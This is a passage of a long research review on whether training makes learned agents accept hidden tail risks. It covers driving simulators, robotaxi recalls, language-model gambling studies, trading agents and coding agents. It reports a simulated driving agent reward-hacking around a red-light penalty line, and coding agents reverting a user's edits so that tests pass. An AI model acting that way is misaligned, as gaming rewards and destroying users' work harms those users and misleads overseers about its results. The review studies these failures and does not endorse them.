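One driving agent learned to run red lights without being penalized. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalized any car that crossed it. The agent sometimes moved into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the line into the junction. This is reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers didn't intend. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this trick. Most of the rest happened because the training simulator and the test used different rules for when a car counts as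 having run the light.

The trick meets the condition of *learning*, and the red light had no effect on the objective once the car had avoided the line. The trick probably adds some risk of a head-on crash, though the reward still penalized any collisions that occurred in training. Sisask and colleagues didn't measure how many crashes the trick caused or how its use changed during training, so it is a possible case of drift, but there is no evidence of *direction*.

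The agents also relied on other drivers to cooperate. In 63 test scenarios, a car on a side road with a stop line met a car on a main road, and they would have collided if neither slowed down. They never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, contrary to the traffic rules. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the agents, behaviour changed in only one scenario. Two copies of the same policy can handle these encounters safely because each responds to the other as it did in training. A human on the main road might keep going, expecting the other car to wait. Self-play would provide no examples of the resulting crash, so the sample could fail to show this exposure.

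Two other studies from 2026 test self-play agents on unfamiliar roads or traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, agents trained on only 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8% of test scenarios with formula-driven traffic. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.8% with 50,000. This looks like a training gap that more varied experience closes.

More practice alone may not be enough. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested versions saved at different points in training, both among copies of themselves and among cars driven by formulas. Even 100 billion steps of self-play didn't close the gap between results in the two kinds of traffic. Testing saved versions in unfamiliar traffic is what the condition of direction requires, but a persistent gap is weaker evidence of drift than a crash rate that rises with training.

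### Risk as a setting

Some dangerous driving in these simulators is there by design. Sisask and colleagues assigned each car a random collision penalty between 0 and 1 and gave the policy that value as an input, to produce a mix of careful and reckless drivers. Cars with a penalty below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions. If cars met at random, about 19% of pairs (1 − 0.9²) would include such a car.

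The policy learned how to drive recklessly, but the researchers chose how reckless it should be. Gigaflow users can likewise make a trained car more likely to run red lights by changing one number, without further training. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) presents tuning agents to a chosen collision rate as useful for testing other vehicles. A crash caused by such a setting is a risk that someone knowingly took, so it isn't drift.

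Drift would mean that training gradually led the agent to more dangerous ways of satisfying the same setting. A researcher could check for this by fixing the penalties at their safest values and testing saved versions of the agent among drivers who don't give way.

### Robotaxi crashes and recalls

On public roads, learned behaviour is much harder to distinguish from settings. Waymo runs thousands of driverless taxis in the United States. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers (2026) notes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. If accurate, that figure counts against any suggestion that these cars are more dangerous overall than the drivers they replace.

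An average can still miss the rarest disasters. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that thinks one at-fault accident would cancel the benefits of 100 million miles of good driving. By the surgeons' rule, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without such an accident to be 95% confident that its cars were worth deploying.

Official records include both individual crashes and repeated mistakes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school in January 2026. One crash is little evidence of how often such crashes happen or whether their rate is changing. Repeated mistakes may be more useful evidence, because they might show a habit becoming more common.

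One such mistake is driving past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 20 cases in one school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo said it had updated its software by November 17, 2025, and it then issued a recall. A year later, the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

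Based on these numbers, the fix seems to have been incomplete, but the risk per mile didn't necessarily go up. Nearly a year of driving followed the update, and people had more reason to report incidents once the problem was public.

The cars also kept entering closed roads. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Rivers describes 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which involved a collision or injury. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and stopped freeway trips nationwide.

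A car that drives among road workers could cause a rare and severe loss. But we can't tell from the incidents whether the behaviour came from a trained network, a hand-written rule or an out-of-date map. It may also be an old weakness that became more visible as the fleet drove more on freeways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the school bus incidents and may eventually identify their cause.

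Waymo has also deliberately made its cars less timid. In June 2025, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described cars starting to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had almost finished crossing. A Waymo manager later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", and that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, where overly passive cars disrupt traffic (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). The host of a WUKY radio interview about the changes mentioned abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns (*Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, 2025).

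This is the closest the robotaxi record comes to an example of risk rising as a company tunes its cars for progress. The pressure is similar to that on the simulated ant, since a car that drives more assertively completes more trips, and any extra crashes may be too rare to notice. But people chose the change, as LJM's managers allegedly chose riskier positions, so it does not meet the condition of learning. The reports also don't show that the change caused more crashes. Overly cautious driving can be dangerous too, for example if a car stops where other drivers don't expect it.

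Crash and near-miss rates per mile for each software version, on the same kinds of road, would show whether risk rose. Waymo would also need to disclose which changes came from further training and which from engineers adjusting the cars' settings.

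## Language models' choices between gambles

Researchers can test a language model's attitude to risk by describing a gamble and asking whether the model would take it. Developers have released versions of some models from before and after particular stages of training, so researchers can compare the versions' choices, which they can't do with the robotaxi records.

Most of this research measures how much risk a model accepts when it is given the odds. Hidden tail exposure depends more on how a model responds to dangers it has rarely or never encountered, and far fewer studies test that.

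### Stated odds and learned odds

A risk preference is a willingness to accept a lower average payoff to avoid uncertainty or to have it. Economists usually measure it with a series of choices between a gamble and a sure amount. For example, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a kind of play money) or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. A model that takes a sure 8 but turns down a sure 7 values the gamble at about 7.5, which is called its certainty equivalent. The gamble pays 10 on average, so this model is risk-averse. A risk-neutral model chooses by average payoff alone.

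In such a test, the prompt states every outcome and its odds. A model offered policy A, which has a 1% chance of losing 150, can work out that the policy loses money on average. If the model accepts anyway, it may be reckless or bad at arithmetic, but the danger was stated in the prompt.

In other tests, the model has to learn the odds from outcomes, either by choosing repeatedly or by reading a list of past payoffs. Only these tests can hide a tail risk from the model. Even a list of 100 payoffs has a 37% chance of omitting a loss that occurs 1% of the time.

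The model does this learning within one conversation and its neural network doesn't change, so the test shows how a finished model treats a small sample of outcomes. Researchers have to compare versions of the model to find out whether training made that treatment better or worse.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Psychologists have used the Iowa Gambling Task since 1994 to test whether people will give up immediate rewards for a better long-term result. The player repeatedly draws cards from four decks without knowing their payoffs. This is a simplified version of the original ones:

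| Deck | Gain per card | Size of penalty | Chance of penalty | Average per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 250 | 50% | −25 |
| B | 100 | 1,250 | 10% | −25 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50% | +25 |
| D | 50 | 250 | 10% | +25 |

Deck B is the closest thing in standard psychology to a test for hidden tail exposure. It pays twice as much as the good decks on nine cards out of ten but loses money in the long run. Deck A loses just as much, though its penalties are frequent enough to be hard to miss. Ten cards from deck B contain no penalty 35% of the time, compared with about 0.1% of the time for deck A.

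In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave a version of the task to five models and 120 people. They presented the decks as treasure chests and changed the payoffs so that the models couldn't rely on having read about the original. Over 80 rounds, all five models chose the good decks more often than the humans did. In the last ten rounds, the models drew mostly from C and D.

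The humans drew from decks C and D about equally. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred deck D, where penalties are rarer, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred deck C. The two decks have the same average, so preferring D is harmless here. The same preference for rare penalties could make deck B attractive to an agent that hadn't yet drawn its penalty, but two of the five models didn't show that preference.

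The task is a lenient test of hidden exposure. Its instructions warn that some chests are worse than others and call this the most important thing to note, a hint that a trading agent wouldn't get. The penalties also appear quickly. A player who draws 20 cards from deck B has an 88% chance of drawing at least one penalty.

An agent's limited memory can make the test harder. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) uses the Iowa task with several kinds of agent, including one that updates a written plan after looking at its last three rounds. If a deck has a 10% chance of a penalty on each draw, three draws from it will include no penalty 73% of the time. The agent would then have to rely on its written plan for any record of an earlier penalty.

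Agents may also stop exploring their options too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents chose 50 times between two partners, one of which was better at the job. They usually settled on one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse one. An agent that tries an option only five times has a 59% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time.

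### A gamble that usually pays

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) tests the pattern most directly. In one task, players chose 100 times between a sure 0 and a gamble that paid 1 with probability 0.9 and lost 10 otherwise. Like selling disaster insurance, the gamble usually paid a little but occasionally lost a lot, and it lost 0.1 on average. A second task reversed the signs, so the gamble resembled a lottery ticket and gained 0.1 on average. Players didn't know the odds, but after each choice they saw what both options had paid.

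The table shows how often players chose the gamble. Some models got the full history again in every prompt, and others had only the earlier messages in the chat.

| Player | Usually +1, rarely −10 | Usually −1, rarely +10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, full history | 90% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 82% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full history | 74% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% |
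| Humans | 71% | 28% |

The models mostly took the gamble with the rare loss and mostly avoided the one with the rare gain, so they behaved as if rare outcomes hardly mattered. Neither a love of risk nor risk aversion would produce this pattern, because the first would make both gambles attractive and the second would make neither attractive. Humans showed the same pattern, slightly less strongly in most comparisons.

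The loss of 10 appeared in the sample about ten times in 100 trials, but after each loss the models usually avoided the gamble for only one round. The rule "choose whatever did better last time" matched 81% to 98% of the models' choices in this task, compared with 67% of the humans' choices. Choosing the option with the better average so far matched only 43% to 56% of the models' choices.

A player who followed the simple rule exactly would take the gamble about 90% of the time, however large the loss. This would be true even if the loss were 1,000 instead of 10, which would lower the gamble's average payoff to −99.1. Real models might react more strongly to a larger loss, but Horowitz and Plonsky didn't test one.

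These models were small and cheap even in 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles in two forms, one with stated odds and one with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, mostly chose the option with the higher average. The choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little when they saw payoffs instead of odds. Ordinary conversational models and most of the smaller open reasoning models moved much further from the higher-average option when they had only the payoffs.

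A model that calculates averages correctly should avoid Horowitz and Plonsky's gamble once it has seen a few losses. But it would still take a gamble whose losses are missing from the list of outcomes it has seen. Better arithmetic would not prevent this mistake, which the developer with 50 clean trials also makes.

### Large bets and distorted odds

Li and colleagues also used the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which the player knows the odds. A coin is in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player guesses the colour of the coin's box and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the current score, then wins or loses that amount. The score returns to 100 every eight rounds.

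The five models nearly always picked the more likely colour. Bet sizes differed greatly between models but changed little with the odds. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% whether the more likely colour covered six boxes or nine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently bet over 60%, GPT-4o generally less than half, and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually under 30%. Humans bet cautiously at poor odds and much more at good ones.

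Betting 95% every time maximizes the average score, but the typical score is very low. Suppose the eight rounds include each mix of boxes once, from 1 red and 9 blue to 9 red and 1 blue, except the even split. A player who always bets 95% on the likelier colour has a 9% chance of winning every round and ending with about 20,900 points. The average is about 2,060, but in 64% of cases the player loses at least twice and ends with fewer than 14.

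This is another form of the coin toss that ruins almost everyone. The losses are frequent and obvious, and the instruction to maximize points favours the bet. Heavy betting here is therefore evidence that models take a known gamble, not that they take on hidden tail exposure.

Li and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these choices and estimated that all five language models distorted probabilities more than humans did, treating likely events as even likelier and unlikely events as even less likely. This distortion could create tail exposure even when the odds are known. Policy A is worse than policy B, but an agent that treated A's 1% chance of a loss as 0.3% would prefer A.

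However, the least likely colour in the task had a 10% chance, so the result is little evidence about much rarer events. The measure may also partly reflect how consistently the models picked the likelier colour. Ge and colleagues, using a different formula and different gambles, found that most leading models gave small stated probabilities slightly *too much* weight. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1 and found distortions in opposite directions. There isn't yet good evidence that language models in general neglect small stated probabilities.

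### How 2026 models compare

Li and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or early 2025. In more recent work, many newer models are close to risk-neutral when given the odds.

Mikaelson and colleagues traced this change across several generations of OpenAI's models. On the gamble for 20 tokens, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers, a risk-neutral model that takes a sure 10 and turns down a sure 9 scores about 9.5.

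The nine models in the main comparison still differed. Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble at 9.10 when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a human. Kimi K3 went from 9.60 to 7.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 9.50. Higher stakes also made several models more cautious. As the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of it that Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty rose from 10% to 24%, and the share for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from zero to about 8%. The researchers excluded a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, because it refused to answer so often.

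Every gamble in that study had 50:50 odds. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that safety researchers may care most about very unlikely, extreme outcomes, which their tests don't cover.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments, answering with a single letter and without reasoning first. All 12 were risk-averse, and the strength of their aversion varied nearly fourfold. Changing the order of the options, or adding one that was clearly worse, could shift how strongly a model favoured one investment over another. The models were less risk-neutral than those tested by Mikaelson and colleagues, possibly because most were older or smaller and all had to answer at once.

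It's also uncertain how well a risk attitude carries over from one task to another. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models steer a simulated drone, assess patients and allocate investments. They compared how much risk each model took when it judged the danger to be at a given level. Five models kept nearly the same order from most cautious to boldest across the tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others was only 0.33, which could easily be chance with so few models.

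In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play poker against copies of themselves in 30 sessions of 100 hands. The most cautious models voluntarily entered about 18% of hands, and the boldest, GPT-5.4, entered about 45%. When the minimum bets rose, most models entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 mainly raised less, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the cautious models, hardly changed.

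Choices between lotteries would have been a poor guide to these differences. Later GPT and Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were both nearly risk-neutral in Mikaelson and colleagues' lotteries. The comparison is rough because the model versions differ and poker also depends on skill. But Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what models do as agents, and they cite other research that found only a weak link between stated preferences and behaviour. Agents that trade or manage budgets offer a more direct test.

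### Comparing models before and after training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions, making it an instruction-tuned model, and may also train it for reasoning. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance to several versions of two small models. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

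| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.8 | 26.9 |
| Instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 22.7 |
| Trained for reasoning (Llama) or mathematics (Qwen) | 24.9 | 27.8 |

Instruction tuning made both models slightly more cautious, but it had a larger effect on how closely they followed requests to be bold or careful. The gap between Llama's scores under the two kinds of request grew from 9.8 points in the base model to 27.5 after instruction tuning. The risk an instruction-tuned model takes may therefore depend more on its instructions than on any risk preference it acquired in training.

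Ge and colleagues compared reasoning models with conversational models from the same families. The reasoning models chose the option with the higher average payoff more often, especially when they knew the odds. The researchers also fitted a risk measure in which 1 is neutral and higher values mean more risk-seeking. For the 7B version of Olmo 3, an open model, the conversational variant scored 0.88 with stated odds and the reasoning variant scored 1.33. When the models saw past payoffs instead, the conversational variant scored 1.25 and the reasoning variant 0.73. Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact values, and these two results don't show a general shift toward risk-seeking.

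They also tested versions of the open models saved after each later stage of training. Neither preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, nor reinforcement learning systematically changed the models' choices. This counts against drift, because reinforcement learning is the stage most like the optimization that could in theory cause it. But the test used only three basic pairs of gambles, and the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, not profit from risky decisions.

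The trend across generations offers some evidence on the other side. In six of the seven model families that Mikaelson and colleagues compared, the newer model chose the option with the better average more often. Many older models had been cautious, so in those families the change meant accepting more risk. The older models also usually calculated the averages correctly, but they more often chose against the better average because of other details of the situation. Among the answers that followed the average, the share that ignored the situation entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

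In one scenario, a model chooses between two systems that set how often it may act without human review. One guarantees a fixed number of independent decisions out of every 100. The other has a 50% chance of allowing 80 and a 50% chance that errors trigger a safety review, which cuts the number to 10. In sample answers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 80 and 10 to get 45 and chose the gamble over a guaranteed 34. Opus 5 preferred even a guaranteed 14 to the gamble, partly because unchecked errors could build up.

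A model that maximizes the number of independent decisions gives no weight to the harm from those errors, because that number doesn't include it, much as a reward for plain profit gives no weight to a market maker's inventory. If training has taught newer models to ignore whatever the stated numbers leave out, it may have removed a useful precaution.

That would be a form of drift, but the evidence for it is weak. The generations differ in size, data and many other respects, so we can't attribute the change to any one kind of training. Opus 5 is recent but cautious. In purely numerical gambles, the newer Llama and GLM models were also more cautious than their predecessors.

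Deliberate training can change a model's risk attitude. Wang and colleagues trained six small models to imitate choosers with various preferences, some risk-seeking. After preference training, the models made the same choice as the choosers they imitated in 85% to 98% of new lotteries. One model trained toward strong risk-seeking became much more risk-seeking on financial questions but changed less on questions about health, ethics or social life. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two levels of risk aversion, both lower than its own, and its choices closely matched them.

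Developers can also train models to reduce tail risk. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a model to avoid rare but severely harmful answers by optimizing conditional value at risk (CVaR), and let users adjust its level of caution.

In all three cases, people chose the model's attitude to risk, as they did with the driving agents that had a setting for recklessness. The experiments show that training that rewards risky choices can make a model more willing to take risks, but not that ordinary training does so by accident.

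### Why a taste for risk is a poor guide

A model can choose risky gambles without having hidden tail exposure. Standard tests often count a model as risk-seeking if it chooses gambles whose rare outcome is a large gain, as with a lottery ticket. In one question that Wang and colleagues used, the riskiest answer is a 5% chance of winning $100,000 instead of $1,000 in cash. A lottery in Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, pays 20 with 10% probability and 0.50 otherwise.

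A risk-averse model can have hidden tail exposure, partly because of how it measures risk. Buchanan and Foster described each investment only by its average return and standard deviation. Consider two investments that fit the same description:

- One gains 2 with probability 0.9 and loses 8 otherwise.
- The other gains nothing with probability 0.9 and gains 10 otherwise.

Both gambles have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so an aversion to standard deviation would not lead a model to avoid the one with the rare loss.

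Risk aversion does not help a model avoid a loss that is missing from the sample. Neither policy A nor policy B shows any variation in 50 loss-free trials, so both cautious and reckless models would choose A for its higher return. A model would hesitate only if it suspected that the record was incomplete.

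## Language-model agents that trade and run software

Developers now give language models trading accounts and access to people's computers. Researchers can check which options an agent bought or sold, how much it borrowed and which files it deleted, instead of relying on its answers about hypothetical gambles.

Unlike the market makers and the Bitcoin agent, most of these agents run on general-purpose models that were not trained to maximize trading profit. If such an agent has hidden tail exposure, the exposure must come from the model's general training, the user's instructions or the software around the model.

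### Agents that could have sold options

Selling options is the most direct way for an agent to sell insurance against disaster. In *LiveOption*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models simulated accounts and replayed market data from 2025. The models could buy or sell options, alone or in combinations. A separate program rejected any order that the account didn't have enough collateral for.

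Two of the tasks consisted of separate episodes. In one, the agents traded around companies' earnings announcements, which can move a share price sharply. In the other, they traded options that expired the same day.

The agents' results had the opposite shape to an option seller's:

| | Earnings announcements | Same-day options |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per model | 90 to 96 | 102 |
| Average return, lowest to highest model | −1.81% to +0.40% | −0.73% to +0.14% |
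| Median return, lowest to highest model | −1.61% to −0.17% | −3.20% to −0.08% |
| Extreme gains, all models | 14 | 24 |
| Extreme losses, all models | 3 | 2 |

Every model had a negative median in both tasks, and extreme gains outnumbered extreme losses by 38 to 5. GPT-OSS-120B shows this lottery-like pattern most clearly. Its average return on same-day options was slightly positive despite a median of −3.20%, because ten extreme gains made up for many losses.

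Results from about a hundred episodes can still mislead. Lo's fund sold puts, yet its record showed no negative skew. The eight models also traded on the same days, so their 38 extreme gains may come from only a few unusual market moves. The agents' positions are better evidence than their returns, and time decay can help interpret those positions.

An option is worth more when it has longer to run, because the price has more time to move in the owner's favour. If the strike equals the current price, the option's value is roughly proportional to the square root of the time left. The call in the hedging experiments cost 3.16 with 63 trading days to go. If the index and its volatility are unchanged when 16 days remain, the call is worth about 3.16 × √(16/63) ≈ 1.6. The owner has lost about 1.6 to time decay and the seller has gained the same amount, so the seller earns the premium gradually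 as the days pass.

Time decay costs a net buyer of options money and earns money for a net seller. Luo and colleagues found that it cost all eight models money in both tasks, with averages of $625 to $3,108 per earnings announcement and $98 to $271 per day of same-day trading. In the same-day task, every model also gained an average of $76 to $211 a day from the part of an option's value that rises with large price moves in either direction. An agent that collected premiums would show a gain from time decay and a loss from price moves even in a year without a crash, which makes time decay a useful test for hidden tail exposure.

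The test has limits. In the earnings task, the breakdown left a large part of the results unexplained, up to $31,340 per announcement for one model. An agent could also be a net buyer of options and still sell a few that pay only in a crash, since these are cheap and lose little value each day. But the figures rule out premium collection as the main strategy in the same-day task.

In another task, the researchers told the agents to sell calls on shares they already held, a strategy called a covered call. The agents did so, but they were following instructions, so this isn't evidence that they preferred to sell options. Covered calls are also fairly safe compared with other ways of selling options. If the share price surges, the seller can hand over the shares, and if it crashes, the loss comes from owning the shares. Seven of the eight models finished 0.6 to 9.4 percentage points behind a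 portfolio that simply held the shares.

When told to hedge, the agents also bought puts to protect their shares, and the puts paid off when prices fell in February and March. The agents kept buying protection after the market settled, and lost what they had gained. All eight finished behind the unhedged portfolio, though seven had a smaller maximum peak-to-trough fall than it did.

Hiding the agents' own positions from them increased their risk. Luo and colleagues reran 24 same-day episodes with each of three models without this information, and the account's largest fall rose from an average of 4.4% to 12.4%. Each model was the same in both versions, so the extra risk came from the software around it.

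### Leverage in two trading fleets

The surrounding software mattered even more in a much larger dataset. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two services where users set up their own language-model traders. In the first, 3,505 accounts used real money to trade 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that mostly began as internet jokes, for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16% of the accounts made a profit, so losses were too common to count as a hidden tail.

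The second service is more relevant because its agents borrowed to trade perpetual swaps, the same contracts the Bitcoin agent traded. With leverage of 5, a trader who puts up $1,000 controls a $5,000 position, so a 20% move against the trader wipes out the $1,000. The exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, the position shortly before that point.

Of 6,400 positions that closed between June 8 and July 24, 2026, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of gross losses. Taken alone, these figures resemble an insurance seller's record, in which a few events cause most of the losses.

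Barton and colleagues also divided the positions into six equal groups by how much the market had been moving in the previous 24 hours:

| Volatility group | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
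| Wildest | 1.75% | 5 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

The same leverage is much riskier in the most volatile group in this table than in the calmest. If hourly moves are independent, a typical daily move is √24 times the hourly one, or about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the most volatile. A 20% loss would take a move about 13 times the typical daily size in the calmest group, but just over twice the typical size in the most volatile.

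But these agents had no steady gains that would lead an optimizer to accept the rare losses. The median return was negative in every group. Even excluding all 205 liquidations, it was about −0.09% in the calmest group and −0.54% in the wildest.

The agents' win rate also doesn't resemble the record of Lo's fund, which rarely had a losing month. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange. The gap between the agents and the retail traders is uncertain. With 353 trades, the usual 95% margin of error is about 5 points, and Barton and colleagues warn that such margins are about 2.5 times too narrow because trades on the same day depend on the same market.

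The danger wasn't well hidden either. Agents that followed price trends and had their trading-frequency slider at its maximum accounted for 128 of the liquidations, or 62%. They held roughly 11% of all positions, so nearly one in five of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of the others. Anyone who watched ten of these agents' positions would probably have seen at least one liquidation.

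In 45% of the turns in which agents opened a position, they stated how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents that stated this distance chose the same position size as agents that didn't. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often, at 5.8% compared with 1.2% for those without one.

These agents also fail the *learning* condition, because a person chose the risk, as with the driving agents whose recklessness was an input. Users set their agent's risk tolerance on a five-level slider, and each step up added about 0.4 to the leverage. When users wrote a specific leverage into their instructions, the agents followed it closely.

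One tendency that may have come from the model was to bet more in volatile markets, where agents should have bet less. The median position was $3,500 in the calmest markets and $5,000 in the most volatile. Almost all the active agents ran on Qwen3.7-plus, and the record has no comparison with an earlier version that could show whether training strengthened this tendency.

*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that an agent's design affects its risk-taking more than the underlying model does. The study tested four agent designs with five language models on two shares and two cryptocurrencies for two months. Some designs traded aggressively and others cautiously, and changing the design altered the results more than changing the model.

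Ordinary software faults can also remove a precaution. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoiding the liquidations. But during one 48-hour period, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their automatic exits. The agents were then more exposed than their users intended because of a software error rather than training.

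Most accounts in this fleet used paper money at live prices. The simulated exchange liquidated positions about twice as late as the real one would, so real accounts would have been liquidated sooner and more often. On the other hand, some users may have chosen riskier settings because they had no real money at stake.

The company behind the fleets has since trained a model on 41,203 recorded agent turns and plans to use reinforcement learning next. It could then test for drift by comparing liquidation rates before and after the training, with the sliders at the same settings.

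### Near-certain bets in prediction markets

Agents can also sell disaster insurance without borrowing or trading options. In a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract pays if a certain bank survives the year, and it costs 97 cents. The buyer will probably gain 3 cents but could lose 97. If the true chance of survival is 95%, the average result is

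0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 97 = −2 cents.

Yet someone who buys 20 such contracts on unrelated events has a 36% chance of winning all 20 and looking like an excellent forecaster.

Language models have had opportunities to take on hidden tail exposure. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models on managing simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. In one part, the models could hold cash or buy either side of ten contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market. One contract was on whether the company behind the cryptocurrency Tether would become insolvent in 2025. A model could have bought "no" and waited for a small, likely gain.

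The results don't suggest that many did. Seventeen of the 21 models lost money, and four lost more than half of their money. Only five made money on more than half of the days. Qwen2.5-72B came closest to earning steadily. It gained on 59% of days, ended up 1.6%, and had the smallest peak-to-trough fall of any model, at 7.5%.

In one case, most agents moved toward the long shot instead, switching on October 13 from "no" to "yes" on whether Russia and Ukraine would agree to a ceasefire in 2025. One model, Grok-3, put the chance at only 15% that day. The agents mentioned news more often than anything else when explaining their trades, so they may simply have overreacted to headlines.

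*Prediction Arena* (2026) describes another live trial, in which agents could search the web and buy either side of contracts on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. According to *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), six models started with $10,000 each and traded for 57 days, and all six lost between 16% and 31%. Losses of this size could come from a few failed bets on near-certain outcomes or from many ordinary bad bets. The trial also had agents on Polymarket. They could search the whole market, but their search tools filtered contracts partly by price movement, which would tend to leave out contracts stuck near 99 cents. The tools may therefore have steered agents away from near-certain bets.

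*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four Kalshi events for a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. The model lost 2.8% overall, compared with 0.1% for an agent that placed small random trades. During the Bitcoin event, its account fell 36% from its peak before finishing 6.5% down. Arora and Malpani attribute the poor result to aggressive trading and large losses at settlement, when each contract becomes worth either $1 or nothing. Buying contracts at either 97 cents or 50 cents can lead to such losses, so telling which the agent did would require the price it paid for each losing contract.

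### When deleting is the quickest way to finish

Drift is probably more likely in coding agents than in these traders, because developers do train coding agents heavily on the kind of work they perform. A coding agent writes and runs software on a user's computer, and it can run commands that permanently delete files.

Most deletions are harmless, since programming creates many temporary files. A careful agent checks what a folder contains before deleting it, or asks the user. Like insurance, this takes a little time on every task and prevents a disaster on very few. If training rewards only finished tasks and takes place on disposable machines, deleting the wrong folder carries no penalty, and the agent could learn to skip the check.

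OpenAI has reported a problem that might have arisen this way. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) states that models for its coding agent, Codex, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a task. Undoing such edits could help a model succeed, for example by making a test pass when a user's half-finished change had caused it to fail.

OpenAI's remedy was to add the missing losses to the training data. It trained GPT-5.2-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. Similarly, the simulated ant learned to stay slow once its training included enough damage.

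Earlier training may not have caused the problem. The models might have destroyed unexpected edits because they had never been trained to work alongside someone else. OpenAI would have to publish how often the models destroyed edits before and after their original reinforcement learning to show whether the cause was drift or a training gap.

### Destructive actions across model versions

Developers have published comparisons between successive models, which are the closest available substitute. OpenAI's test places a user's changes in the agent's way and measures how often the agent avoids destroying them, with a score of 1 meaning always.

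| Model | Avoidance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
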